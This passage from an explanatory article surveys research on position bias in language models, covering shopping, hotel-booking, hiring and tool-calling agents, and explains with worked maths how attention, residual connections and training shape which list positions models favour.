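| Gemini 2.5 Flash, bottom row | 9% | 6% | 14% | 12% |

All three models favoured the top row, but each favoured different columns, so no single place on the page is best for every agent. The top left corner was by far the best place for GPT-4.1 but mediocre for the other two.

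Dividing the row coefficient by the price coefficient gives the value of the top row in money. For Claude Sonnet 4, 1.224 / 1.623 = 0.754, and e<sup>0.754</sup> is 2.13, so a lamp that costs $20 in the bottom row could cost about $42.50 in the top row and sell equally well. The corresponding price rise is 91% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two larger figures are less certain because the experiment mostly changed prices by about a third or less, and a doubling is near the edge of what it tested.

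A seller can often buy a better position with an advertisement, but the "Sponsored" tag made all three models less likely to choose a product. For Claude Sonnet 4, the tag lowers the log-odds of selection by 0.135, so an advertisement that moves a product to the top row still triples its odds. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the tag lowers the log-odds by 0.263 and the top row raises them by 0.344, so the odds rise by only 8%.

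Some shops may send agents plain data instead of a web page. Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment using a ranked list in JSON (a text format for structured data) without images. The position effects remained, so they do not come only from the way models process screenshots. With identical products, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the first in the list 30% of the time and the last 4%. GPT-4.1 also favoured first place, while Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured third. Telling the agents to ignore position did not remove the effect with either screenshots or JSON.

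A model update can change where products sell best. In a test that varied only the products' positions, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview slightly favoured the bottom row, with a coefficient of −0.07 for the top row. Its replacement, Gemini 2.5 Flash, clearly favoured the top row, with a coefficient of 0.59. In the main experiment, the replacement's coefficient rose from 0.34 in early August 2025 to 0.66 in late September under the same model name. The other two models' preferences barely changed.

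### Booking a hotel

PriceBench, Kireyev's hotel benchmark, covers 28 models. Its 3,600 tasks use 179 real hotels in New York. Half the tasks include two hotels and half include three.

The five models locked to a position followed the listing order in 88% to 100% of their choices: Llama 3.2 1B (100%), Mistral 7B (99.5%), Qwen3 0.6B (98.5%), and Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B (both 88.2%). All their answers in the two-hotel tasks were valid, so failure to follow the instructions does not explain the pattern. Adding randomness to the output did not help. Four of the five still chose the first hotel about 90% of the time or more, and Qwen3 0.6B's choices became close to random.

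The other 23 models responded to the hotels' attributes to varying degrees, but not all of them were free of position bias. Suppose a model picks the first-listed hotel in both orders on a share *a* of the tasks, and the second-listed in both orders on a share *b*. It picks the same hotel both times on the rest, where that hotel is first in exactly one of the two orders. The share of choices that go to the first-listed hotel is then

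$$r = a + \frac{1 - a - b}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a - b}{2}$$

Order decides the outcome on a share *a* + *b* of the tasks, which is at least |*a* − *b*| = |2*r* − 1|. The Qwen3 models in this group chose the first-listed hotel about 20% of the time. If that rate holds for the two-hotel tasks, order decided at least 60% of them. Mistral-Nemo 12B had a similarly strong bias in the opposite direction, choosing the first-listed hotel 80.7% of the time. These models could be risky booking agents even though they don't always choose the same position.

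Mistral-Nemo also favored the first hotel in lists of five, choosing it 55.5% of the time. The models with weaker bias that Kireyev retested chose the first hotel in 2% to 10% of cases. If the hotels were in random order, an unbiased model would choose the first one about 20% of the time, so these models may have been biased against it, although Kireyev treats their choices as a healthy spread over the list.

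### First in the list or first to reply?

An agent may receive its options one at a time instead of in a list. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market where customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, and pay for the offer they want. This makes it possible to separate the effect of a business's search rank from the effect of its reply speed.

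The first test rotated three identical businesses through the three places in the search results. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each place about equally often. The small model Qwen3-4B chose the third-listed business 57.1% of the time when looking for a restaurant and 66.7% when looking for a contractor.

The order in which offers arrived mattered far more. Every model favoured the first offer and rarely chose the third. GPT-4.1 had the weakest preference, choosing the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always accepted the first.

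Accepting the first offer to arrive differs from position bias in a list, because an agent can pay before the other offers reach its prompt. It is closer to the cascade model of clicks, in which a user leaves at the first satisfactory result. It is harmless when the offers are identical, but it harms the customer when a better offer is still on its way, and it rewards businesses for replying quickly instead of improving their prices.

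A separate experiment in the same market suggests that customers lose out, though not necessarily for this reason. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit after paying fell by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, but by only 4.3% with GPT-4o. Bansal and colleagues suggest that longer lists led the agents to contact more unsuitable businesses and accept their early offers. They did not make the agents wait for every offer, which would have tested this explanation.

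### Shortlisting applicants

Position bias can put the wrong person on a shortlist if one CV is better than the other, but if two CVs are equally good and their order is random, letting order decide is no worse than tossing a coin. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) tried to distinguish these cases by changing the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. They asked each question with the options in both orders, first at temperature zero and then many times at temperature one.

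| Type of choice | At temperature zero | At temperature one, over both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | The same candidate wins in both orders | That candidate wins more than half the time |
| Fragile | The same position wins in both orders | One candidate wins more than half the time |
| Indifferent | The same position wins in both orders | Each candidate wins half the time |

Their numerical example shows how a preference can be hidden at temperature zero. Suppose a model scores A at 5.0 and B at 5.1, and being listed first adds 0.2. Whichever candidate is listed first wins, so the model appears indifferent. If the first candidate's score also varies randomly by up to 0.4 in either direction, B wins 87.5% of the time when listed first and 37.5% when listed second. B's overall win rate of 62.5% reveals the model's fragile preference for it.

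One study tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B on CVs for four professions and on paint colours for a child's room, at four levels of quality. Order decided almost every choice of colour at temperature zero, but at temperature one a preference between the two colours emerged in eight of the 12 combinations of model and quality level. One CV won 1.5 times as often as its rival at temperature one. Order can therefore make a model choose the candidate it would choose less often on average.

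The study can't show how common fragile choices are, because Yin and colleagues selected only pairs of colours in which neither consistently won. The models tested are also from 2024.

The models tended to choose the first CV when the CVs were strong and the second when they were weaker. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first only at the highest of the four quality levels, while Llama 3 8B favoured it at the top two. An average over good and bad applicants could therefore hide a strong bias at each level. With three CVs, GPT-4o-mini often favoured the middle one.

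Position also had a larger effect than gender. At temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini chose the woman in 54.8% of mixed-gender pairs, but it chose the candidate in the favoured position in 92.8%, almost as often as in same-gender pairs (93.6%). Claude 3 Haiku chose the candidate in the favoured position in 84.3% of mixed-gender pairs, and Llama 3 8B did so in 72.3%.

A larger experiment, first released as a preprint (Rozado, 2025), found a weaker but widespread preference for the candidate listed first. The journal version, *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026), covers 22 models and 70 professions, with ten job descriptions per profession. Each model received a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and then the same CVs with the names swapped. This produced about 30,700 usable decisions.

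The models chose the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time and the woman 56.9% of the time. The CVs were paired at random, so the first one was no better on average. Of the 22 models, 21 favoured the first candidate, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model, favoured the second. When "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" replaced the names, the models chose "Candidate A" 52.3% of the time, so the label had much less influence than the position.

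Language models wrote all of the CVs from similar instructions, which made the candidates unusually close in quality. Order would probably matter less in an initial screening, where applications vary more in quality. Rozado argues that the test is more like a final round, where candidates are often closely matched. In a follow-up report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, Rozado (2026) again found that most models preferred the first-listed candidate when being chosen was a good outcome.

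Random order at least spreads the advantage among applicants. If a recruiter's software sorts applicants by surname, someone called Adams may come first in every comparison for every vacancy.

### Calling tools

Agents also have to choose between tools that do the same job. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected ten groups of five interchangeable tools, such as five weather services, and wrote 100 requests for each group. They ran every request five times, rotating the list so that each tool came first once.

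To measure position bias, they compared the share of calls going to each position, *P<sub>i</sub>*, with an even split over the *K* positions:

$$\delta_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left| P_i - \frac{1}{K} \right|$$

The result is the share of calls that would have to move to another position to make the split even. With five tools, it is 0 if the split is already even and 0.8 if every call goes to the same position. Applying the same formula to the tools instead of their positions measures a preference for particular tools.

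| Model | Position bias | Tool bias |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.17 | 0.33 |

A score of 0.50 is large. A model would get that score if it sent 70% of its calls to the first tool and 7.5% to each of the other four.

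Models relied more on position in groups where no tool was a clear favourite. This is partly a result of how the scores are calculated. If a model always calls the same tool, the rotation puts that tool in each position equally often, so the position bias must be zero and the tool bias 0.8. If it always calls the first tool listed, the two scores are reversed. But the pattern also fits the results for judges, whose verdicts depend most on order when the answers are close.

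A tool's provider may earn money from every call, so a registry that lists tools in a fixed order can shift income from one company to another. Shuffling the list would spread the advantage of first place among the tools, but it would not remove the preference for particular tools. Blankenstein and colleagues found that this preference depended most on how closely a tool's description matched the request.

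### Decision models and long lists

Developers can use a decision model such as Jev for such choices. It returns a probability for every option in a single pass, which makes it fast enough to sort customers' messages or pick an agent's next tool. Often the next program acts on the result without a person checking it.

Liu and colleagues at Cornell University surveyed ten decision models in November 2026. Eight were open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters, and the other two were Jev and OpenAI's Decisions API. The survey reports retention, which is worst-case accuracy (the share of questions a model gets right under every order) divided by average accuracy. A model with 80% average accuracy and 60% worst-case accuracy has a retention of 75%. On the MMLU-Pro exam, retention ranged from 35.8% to 86.5%.

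Retention fell sharply as lists grew longer. On the request-sorting dataset CLINC150, the Decisions API kept 97.8% of its average accuracy with four options and 44.2% with all 151. On a similar dataset, MASSIVE, retention for the open 4-billion-parameter model Intern-Decision fell from 96.8% with four options to 7.5% with 60.

However, the survey tests longer lists in more orders, which lowers retention by itself. If a model had the same independent chance *e* of an error under each of *K* orders, then

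$$\text{retention} = \frac{(1 - e)^K}{1 - e} = (1 - e)^{K - 1}$$

A retention of 97.8% with four orders implies an *e* of about 0.7%. At that rate, retention with 151 orders would be only 33%, lower than the Decisions API's actual 44.2%. The drop in the API's retention is therefore weak evidence that a longer list makes each decision less stable. For Intern-Decision, the same calculation predicts 53% retention with 60 options, but the actual figure was 7.5%, so that model almost certainly did become more sensitive to order. In practice, errors tend to cluster on the same questions, which would make both predictions higher.

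Errors also build up over a series of decisions. Liu and colleagues tested ten models on 190 tasks from Mind2Web, a dataset of website tasks that require a model to choose the right action at every step. For Mammoth 27B, the most robust model in their other tests, retention was 88.8% after the first step and 53.8% by the fifth. Five independent steps at 88.8% would give 55%, so the decline is about what compounding predicts. Retention was below 50% by the fifth step for eight of the ten models. By the tenth step, reordering the options changed the sequence of actions more than half the time for nine models and 46.6% of the time for the other.

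### Do larger or more capable models depend less on order?

Larger models tend to be less biased, but size doesn't reliably predict how biased a particular model will be. In the tool experiment, larger models were noticeably less biased than smaller ones, and Qwen3 235B had the lowest position bias in the table. In PriceBench, all five models that followed the listing order were small, but two of them had 8 billion parameters, while the smaller Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma3 4B responded to the hotels' attributes.

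Training seems to matter at least as much as size. Liu and colleagues compared open decision models of about 4 billion parameters on three datasets, where the flip rate was 7.8% for d3-mini, 24.1% for Kev and 30.2% for Intern-Decision. On MMLU-Pro and Mind2Web, reordering lowered the accuracy of d3-nano, which has 2.2 billion parameters, by only about three points more than that of Mammoth 27B.

Greater capability may help mainly by making models respond more strongly to the options themselves. Among 18 of the PriceBench models that passed the position test, scores on a public capability index had a correlation of 0.63 with how consistently the hotels' attributes explained the models' choices. The scores did not reliably predict whether a model preferred cheap hotels or good ones.

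The more strongly a model responds to price, the smaller the price difference needed to offset a given position effect. If first place adds 0.8 to the log-odds of choosing a hotel, Kireyev's estimates of price sensitivity imply that the first hotel would have to cost about 12% more than the second for GPT-5.4 to be equally likely to choose either. For Qwen3 30B-A3B, the least price-sensitive of the models that responded to price, it would have to cost more than seven times as much.

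On this account, even a capable model should depend on order when the options are nearly equal. GPT-5.4 fits this prediction. It responded to price more strongly than any other model in PriceBench, but it changed its verdict on most of the near-identical story pairs in LechMazur's benchmark when their order was swapped.

The first test in Magentic Marketplace seems to contradict this, since the stronger models showed almost no preference for search position among identical businesses. But those agents exchanged messages with businesses before paying, so they may have chosen by which offer arrived first instead. When GPT-4.1 had to choose directly from a page in ACES, it strongly favoured the top left corner.

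The shopping-page, marketplace and tool experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so their exact figures may not apply to the strongest agents of late 2026. The ten decision models in the Cornell survey are current, and all of them lost accuracy when the order changed.

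## Why do language models favour some positions?

Position bias has several causes, which can reinforce or offset each other. The architecture of most language models tends to give extra influence to the beginning and end of a prompt. Training can strengthen, weaken or reverse that tendency, and a preference for labels such as "A" can add to it. Experiments support each of these causes, but no one can yet predict from a model's design which list position it will favour.

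### How order enters the computation

A language model processes a prompt in a stack of layers, often between 30 and 80 of them. Each token has a state, which is a list of numbers. In every layer, an attention step mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Attention updates token *i* with a weighted average of information from the tokens it can draw on. Under causal attention the weights are

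$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{z_{ik}}} \quad \text{for } j \le i$$

and zero for later tokens. The score *z<sub>ij</sub>* measures how relevant token *j* is to token *i*.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* that only two parts of this process depend on a token's position. The causal rule determines which tokens are in the sum, and the position encoding changes the scores. Deleting both would remove position bias, but the model could then no longer tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

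To find out which positions models favour, Wang and colleagues gave the small model Llama-3-8B a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They compared its accuracy with and without attention between the documents. The results suggested that causal attention generally favours distant text, while rotary position encoding, the most common kind, favours nearby text.

### An example with three tokens

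Take a prompt of three tokens, and suppose each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. The weights are then

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 \\ \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 \end{pmatrix}$$

The last row matters most, because the model predicts the next word from the state of the last token. After one layer, that state is an equal mix of all three tokens. The second layer averages the three states again, but by now the second token's state is half made up of the first token, and the third token's state is one third made up of it. The shares in the last state become

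$$\begin{aligned} \text{first token:} \quad & \tfrac13\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13\right) = \tfrac{11}{18} = 61\% \\ \text{second token:} \quad & \tfrac13\left(0 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13\right) = \tfrac{5}{18} = 28\% \\ \text{third token:} \quad & \tfrac13\left(0 + 0 + \tfrac13\right) = \tfrac{2}{18} = 11\% \end{aligned}$$

The first token has the most influence, although no token gives it extra weight, because information from it is already mixed into every later token.

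In a real model, each layer uses a residual connection, which adds the result of attention to a token's old state instead of replacing that state. If each new state is half old state and half attention, the shares after two layers are 32%, 24% and 44%, which form a U shape with the middle token lowest.

Position encodings usually give more weight to recent tokens. Suppose each step closer doubles a token's weight, so that the third token's weights on the first, second and third tokens are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4. The table shows how much each token influences the last state.

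| | 2 layers | 4 layers | 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 61%, 28%, 11% | 89%, 10%, 1% | 99.8%, 0.2%, 0% |
| Half attention, half old state | 32%, 24%, 44% | 56%, 24%, 20% | 90%, 8%, 2% |
| The same, with a pull toward recent tokens | 15%, 23%, 62% | 32%, 30%, 38% | 69%, 22%, 9% |

Extra layers move influence toward the start, while residual connections and the position encoding keep more of it at the end. The U shape appears when these effects roughly balance.

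Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, analyses even attention in long prompts and finds a U-shaped position bias in untrained networks. Causal attention and residual connections are enough to produce it, even without a position encoding.

### What happens in deep models

With attention alone, the drift toward the start has no limit. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove this in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. Let *P<sub>ij</sub>*(*t*) be the share of token *j* in the state of token *i* after *t* layers. Then, for every token *i*,

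$$\lim_{t \to \infty} P_{i1}(t) = 1, \qquad P_{ij}(t) \le C\,(1 - (j-1)\epsilon)^t \quad \text{for } 1 < j \le i$$

where *C* and ε are constants between 0 and 1. The first token ends up with all the influence, and the limit on the other tokens' shares shrinks fastest for the latest ones. The result depends on the weights *A<sub>ij</sub>* never being exactly zero. At every layer, each later token therefore takes in a little more of the first one, while the first can take in nothing from the others.

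The proof assumes that the matrices behind the attention scores stay within a fixed size and that the transformations applied to the states do not grow without limit from layer to layer. It covers a simplified model with one attention operation per layer and no residual connections, feed-forward networks or position encoding.

Wu and colleagues then add an encoding that multiplies a token's weight by *e*<sup>−*m*</sup> for each step of distance. A single layer now favours the nearest tokens. Over *t* layers, however, the greatest influence comes from a token approximately

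$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^m - 1}$$

steps back. With *m* = 0.1, that is 95 tokens after 10 layers and 190 after 20. Rotary encoding leads to a similar trade-off, but its pull toward recent tokens is weaker.

They also trained small attention-only networks to find a matching item in a list, where the match was equally likely to be at any position. Deeper networks favoured early items more strongly, whichever position encoding they used.

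These results may also explain attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention despite carrying little meaning, usually at the start of the prompt. In the theory, influence collects on any token that feeds into all the others. If every token can draw on a block of opening tokens, the influence spreads over that block, and other researchers have observed sinks on all the tokens in such blocks.

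A language model could favour the first candidate because each token in the list has somewhat less influence than the one before. An attention sink on the first token of the prompt doesn't by itself help the first candidate, because a prompt usually opens with instructions. If all the influence went to an instruction, none of the candidates would have any.

Real models don't collapse in this way, a mismatch that Wu and colleagues left as an open problem. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) address it in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* by including residual connections. They describe layer *t* as

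$$R_t = (1 - \lambda_t)\, I + \lambda_t A_t$$

where *I* keeps each token's old state and λ<sub>t</sub> is the weight of attention, between 0 and 1. The second row of the table has λ = ½ in every layer. Real models have a different λ in each layer, so Herasimchyk and colleagues measure it.

They prove that collapse depends on the total amount of mixing, which is the sum of the λ values over infinitely many layers. If the sum is infinite, the first token ends up with all the influence, but if it is finite, every token keeps some. With λ = ½ in every layer, the sum is infinite, which is why the first token already has 90% after ten layers. If λ instead halves from layer to layer (½, ¼, ⅛ and so on), the sum is 1, and the third token keeps about 47% of the influence on its own state however many layers follow.

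This theorem needs assumptions similar to those of Wu and colleagues, plus a limit on how strongly the position encoding can favour one token over another. It also assumes infinitely many layers, while real models have a limited number. Herasimchyk and colleagues do not show that the sum would be finite for real models.

For models with a realistic number of layers, they prove that each extra layer of causal attention moves influence toward the start of the prompt, while stronger residual connections and a position encoding that favours recent tokens move it toward the end. They assume that later tokens never put a larger share of their attention on the opening stretch of a prompt than earlier tokens do, which was very nearly true in the models they checked.

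They tested the theory on ten models, with 3 to 176 billion parameters, and three collections of text, which makes 30 settings. In each setting, they measured how strongly a small change to each token affected the probability of the predicted next word. They then calculated how far, as a share of the prompt's length, the predicted influence would have to move on average to match the measurements. This distance was 0.62 with attention alone and 0.60 with λ fixed at ½, but only 0.09 with the measured λ values. The half-and-half mixing in the worked example is therefore useful as an illustration, but it describes deep models poorly because it puts nearly all the influence at the start.

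They also ran a causal test in six models, multiplying the output of every attention step by 0.8 or 1.2 and predicting whether the first and last tenths of the prompt would gain or lose influence. The predictions had the right direction in all 24 comparisons, although four of the changes were too small to distinguish from zero and most were smaller than predicted.

### From influence to lost in the middle

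The U shape resembles a well-known weakness called "lost in the middle". *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) traces it to a 2024 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues, who found that models used information best when it was at the beginning or end of a long input and worst when it was in the middle. Herasimchyk and colleagues do not present the theory as the explanation for this weakness. They measured influence on the next word of ordinary text, not success at finding facts or choosing candidates.

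The theory also does not guarantee a U shape. The paper gives a three-token example that satisfies the theory's assumptions about causal attention, but the middle token has 84% of the influence.

Studies also differ on how position preferences change from layer to layer. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) estimated how much each input position contributes to the next-word prediction through each layer. The preference for recent words grew steadily with depth, while the preference for early words was slight and faded. Wu and colleagues predict that early tokens gain influence with depth. The first finding concerns the contribution through a single layer and the second concerns the mixture accumulated across layers, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but a claim about "deeper layers" depends on which of these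 the researchers measured.

The pattern that Rahimi and colleagues found persisted when they scrambled the words, so the model's internal structure must account for much of it. That structure depends on training as well as architecture.

A candidate's text can strongly influence a model's answer without making the model favour that candidate. For example, a CV showing that an applicant lacks a required licence can influence the answer by ruling the applicant out. A theory of influence can explain why a model makes poor use of the middle of a list, but it needs a further step to explain why the model picks the first candidate.

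### What training can teach

In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) suggest that the U shape arises partly because some positions matter more than others in the tasks a model learns from. They trained versions of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 from scratch on two tasks from research on human memory, using lists of 64 nouns.

In the first task, the models had to repeat the whole list in any order, so every position was equally important. They learned to do this almost perfectly, but tended to begin with the first items. In the second task, the models had to repeat only the last *n* words, with *n* drawn at random from 1 to 7. The last word was part of every answer, the seventh from the end was part of one answer in seven, and earlier words were never needed. These models recalled the words nearest the end best.

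When Salvatore and colleagues trained models on the two tasks together, the GPT-2 models recalled the beginning and end of the list better than the middle. Llama 3.2, the largest model in the study at about 1 billion parameters, still recalled nearly everything, but it now started its answers from either end of the list.

The preference for the end follows directly from the second task. The preference for the start is more surprising, since the first task rewarded all positions equally. Salvatore and colleagues attribute it partly to processing the list in one direction. A recurrent network, which also reads words in order, showed the same preference, whereas T5, whose encoder lets every word draw on every other, did not. The two networks differ in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive but does not isolate the effect of processing in one direction.

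They also disrupted the layers with strong attention sinks. This removed the advantage of the first words and lowered recall across the whole list, but it had little effect on the task with only the last few words. Sinks therefore seem to help with recall from the whole list, although disrupting entire layers affects more than the sinks. These experiments all tested recall, not choosing the best item.

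Wu and colleagues found a similar role for training data in their small networks. Networks with a position encoding developed a U shape when the right item was always first or last in the training lists, but not when it could be anywhere. A U shape in an untrained network therefore does not guarantee a U shape in the accuracy of a trained one.

Rerankers often learn from lists in which position predicts relevance. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* examined a widely used set of 40,000 training examples, built from 5,000 MS MARCO queries and GPT-4's rankings. In that set, passages near the top of the input were much more likely to be near the top of the correct ranking.

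The choice model from the section on measurement shows what a reranker can learn from this. If the best passage is at position *k* in a share *p<sub>k</sub>* of the training lists, and the text provides separate evidence of quality, the position effect that gives the most accurate predictions is

$$c_k = \ln p_k + \text{constant}$$

Suppose the best passage is first in 20% of the training lists and twentieth in 2%. The ideal advantage of first place over twentieth is then ln(0.20 / 0.02) = 2.3 in log-odds, which multiplies a passage's odds by ten. This advantage is useful if new lists follow the same pattern, but it becomes a bias if they don't.

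In the most direct test, Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, trained four versions of each of eight retrievers on Wikipedia articles and questions written so that the answer was in a chosen part of the article. One version was trained with all the answers at the beginning, one with all of them in the middle, one with all of them at the end, and one with an even mix. The number of examples and the article lengths were practically the same for each version.

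In all eight cases, the favoured position followed the training data. Some of the models had causal attention and others did not, and they used several position encodings, except for one model that used none. Before this training, the models with causal attention had favoured the end of a text and the others had slightly favoured the beginning, so the training overrode their initial tendencies. The even mix made the retrievers much less sensitive to position.

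This is strong evidence that training can determine the direction of a bias. However, it concerns where the answer is inside a document, not where a candidate is in a list, and the largest of these models had only 1.1 billion parameters.

Some apparent bias may come from the software around the model. A reranker that writes out its ranking sometimes omits passages, and the surrounding software usually adds them at the end in their original order. Those passages then stay in input order in the final ranking, even if the model had no preference between them.

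### How labels add to the bias

A label can have its own effect on the choice. In the choice model, the score of candidate *a* at position *k* with label *l* becomes

$$s_a + c_k + b_l$$

where *b<sub>l</sub>* is the model's preference for the label. Suppose that a model with two equally good options favours the second position by 0.5 and the letter "A" by 0.5. With the usual labels, "A" comes first and the two preferences cancel out, so the model appears unbiased. If a developer removes the letters, the model chooses the second option 62% of the time. If the developer keeps the letters but swaps them, so that "A" is second, the figure is 73%.

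A model that answers with a letter can favour a particular letter for reasons unrelated to the options, such as how often that letter appears in similar answers in its training data. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) points out that this explanation can be tested by changing the labels, which should move the preference. The earlier experiments with GPT-3.5 fit this prediction, since removing the letters eliminated most of its bias.

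*When the Judge Acts* (2026) reports the opposite case, a preference that persisted when the labels changed. A Qwen model was asked to choose the best of several images. When unrelated two-character codes replaced the letters labelling the images, it still picked the first image 51.8% of the time, compared with the 27.8% expected if it had no position preference.

Many tests don't separate a preference for a letter from a preference for a position. In *PageRecall* (2026), a question-answering system chose "D" for 22 of 50 questions, about twice as often as expected, but "D" was also the last option. *GYROval* cites a study in which 43 models favoured "A" even with the options in random order. If "A" still labelled whichever option came first, the models could have been favouring either the letter or the first position.

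Models can also learn to associate labels with particular positions. In the recruitment model that Du and Liu trained, each letter worked best in its usual place in the alphabet. Worked examples in the prompt also affect position bias. Li and colleagues found that using each answer letter equally often in the examples could make the bias worse in models with fewer than a trillion parameters.

### What changes in a long list

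Long lists can be used to test how far influence or attention can explain a decision. Lin and colleagues gave models between 5 and 160 candidates, only one of which was correct. On HotpotQA, where the model must find a passage that helps answer a question, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 95.3% with 5 candidates to 62.2% with 160. The accuracy of the larger Qwen3-30B fell from 99.3% to 91.2%.

In further tests on medical diagnoses, GPT-5.4 got 98.5% right with 5 candidates, 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640. The three open models tested got 9% or less with 640.

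Longer prompts alone did not cause such large losses. Adding as many as 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text changed average accuracy by between −6.5 and +6.4 points, depending on the model and task. This control is imperfect because the added text was repetitive, easy to ignore, and less than half as long as a prompt with 160 diagnoses.

Lin and colleagues also compared the model's score for the right answer with its score for the strongest wrong one. The gap shrank as the list grew, mainly because the right answer's score fell. They interpret this as a loss of confidence in the right answer, but the gap would shrink somewhat even without bias. If the model gives the right answer 100 times as much weight as each wrong one, the right answer's probability is 96% (100/104) with 5 candidates and 39% (100/259) with 160. The strongest of 159 wrong answers is also likely to have more weight than the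 strongest of 4.

The evidence for an effect of position is stronger. Lin and colleagues first ran the list without the right answer to find the model's favourite wrong answer, then inserted the right answer at different places. The later it appeared, the more often the model still chose the wrong answer it had favoured, though some stronger models did slightly better when the right answer came last. The models' overall choices also fit this general pattern. Even Qwen3-30B made 46% of its choices from the first fifth of 160 diagnoses.

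With 80 candidates on HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini both chose mostly from the front of the list, but their attention did not follow the same pattern. Llama-3.1-8B spread its attention fairly evenly over the list. Phi-4-mini directed more of its attention to the later candidates, so its attention alone would wrongly suggest that it favours them.

This result rules out the simple idea that a model picks whatever receives the most attention. It doesn't refute the theory of Herasimchyk and colleagues, which covers influence through all the layers, including indirect routes that an attention map can leave out. But none of these studies calculated that accumulated influence for a long list and compared it with the model's choices. Lin and colleagues describe their findings as patterns of behaviour, not a full causal account.

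### Which parts of a model carry the bias?

A stronger way to explain a choice is to change part of the model and see whether the choice changes. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, did this with 41 open models that compare pairs of answers. They ranked the attention heads (the separate attention operations within each layer) by their effect on position bias, then switched off the highest-ranked ones. This reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. Switching off heads selected on one benchmark also reduced the bias by 51% on others.

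A small set of heads therefore causes a considerable part of the bias in actual verdicts. Much of the bias remained, though, so these heads are not the only cause.

Mukherjee and Sitaram also tested the common shortcut of estimating a component's importance from its direct contribution to the output. These estimates had a correlation of only 0.31 with the measured effects of disabling the components. About 82% of the biased effect reached the verdict indirectly, through other parts of the model. Feed-forward networks appeared to carry more of this indirect effect than attention did, which is a problem for explanations based only on attention, including the theories above.

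The bias also seems to arise well before the model produces its answer. In the same 41 judges, changing the internal states could reverse a verdict at layers starting a little over halfway through the model. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) gave models two contradictory pieces of evidence and found that their internal states were shifted toward the first piece at every layer. A preference for a particular answer letter at the final step could not produce that pattern alone.

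### Why the favoured position differs between models

Architecture alone does not determine which positions a model favours. Models with similar designs can favour different positions, and a single model does not always favour the same one. Llama-3.2-3B favoured late films in one of the earlier studies and early-middle films in another, after extra training and with a different scoring method.

GPT-4o-mini favours different positions in different tasks. It usually preferred the first answer in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, but when it compared summaries in *BayesJudge*, it chose the second position in both orders on 273 pairs and the first on only 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second position even more strongly, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much closer to balanced, choosing the second on 68 pairs and the first on 38.

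The layout of the prompt may explain some of these reversals. The theories of influence concern a token's position in the whole prompt, not a candidate's position in the list. Any preference for recent text therefore favours the last candidate if the prompt ends there, but favours the instructions if a page of them follows the list. None of these studies tested this prediction directly.

Architecture alone also doesn't easily explain how position bias varies with model size. Larger models usually have more layers, and Wu and colleagues predict that more layers increase bias towards the start. But Li and colleagues found that position bias was generally more severe in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters. This may be because larger models detect differences in quality more reliably, so the same preference for a position changes fewer of their choices.

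Training is the best-supported explanation for why models favour different positions, because when Yu and colleagues changed only the training data, the favoured position changed with it. This explanation is hard to test for commercial models, since their developers do not publish enough detail about the training data to check where the right answers were.

These accounts all concern the average advantage of a position. They do not explain why the same order favours different candidates on different questions, which makes up much of the order sensitivity in some models. Causal attention may be one cause, because the model's representation of each candidate depends on the candidates before it. Reordering them can therefore change the choice even when no position has an advantage on average.

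## Does reasoning or an instruction to ignore order remove the bias?

Reasoning before answering usually reduces a model's position bias when the question has a right answer that the model can work out. When the choice is a matter of preference, the results are mixed, and in some small models reasoning made the bias stronger. Telling a model to ignore order does little to reduce the bias in either case.

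### Why reasoning might help

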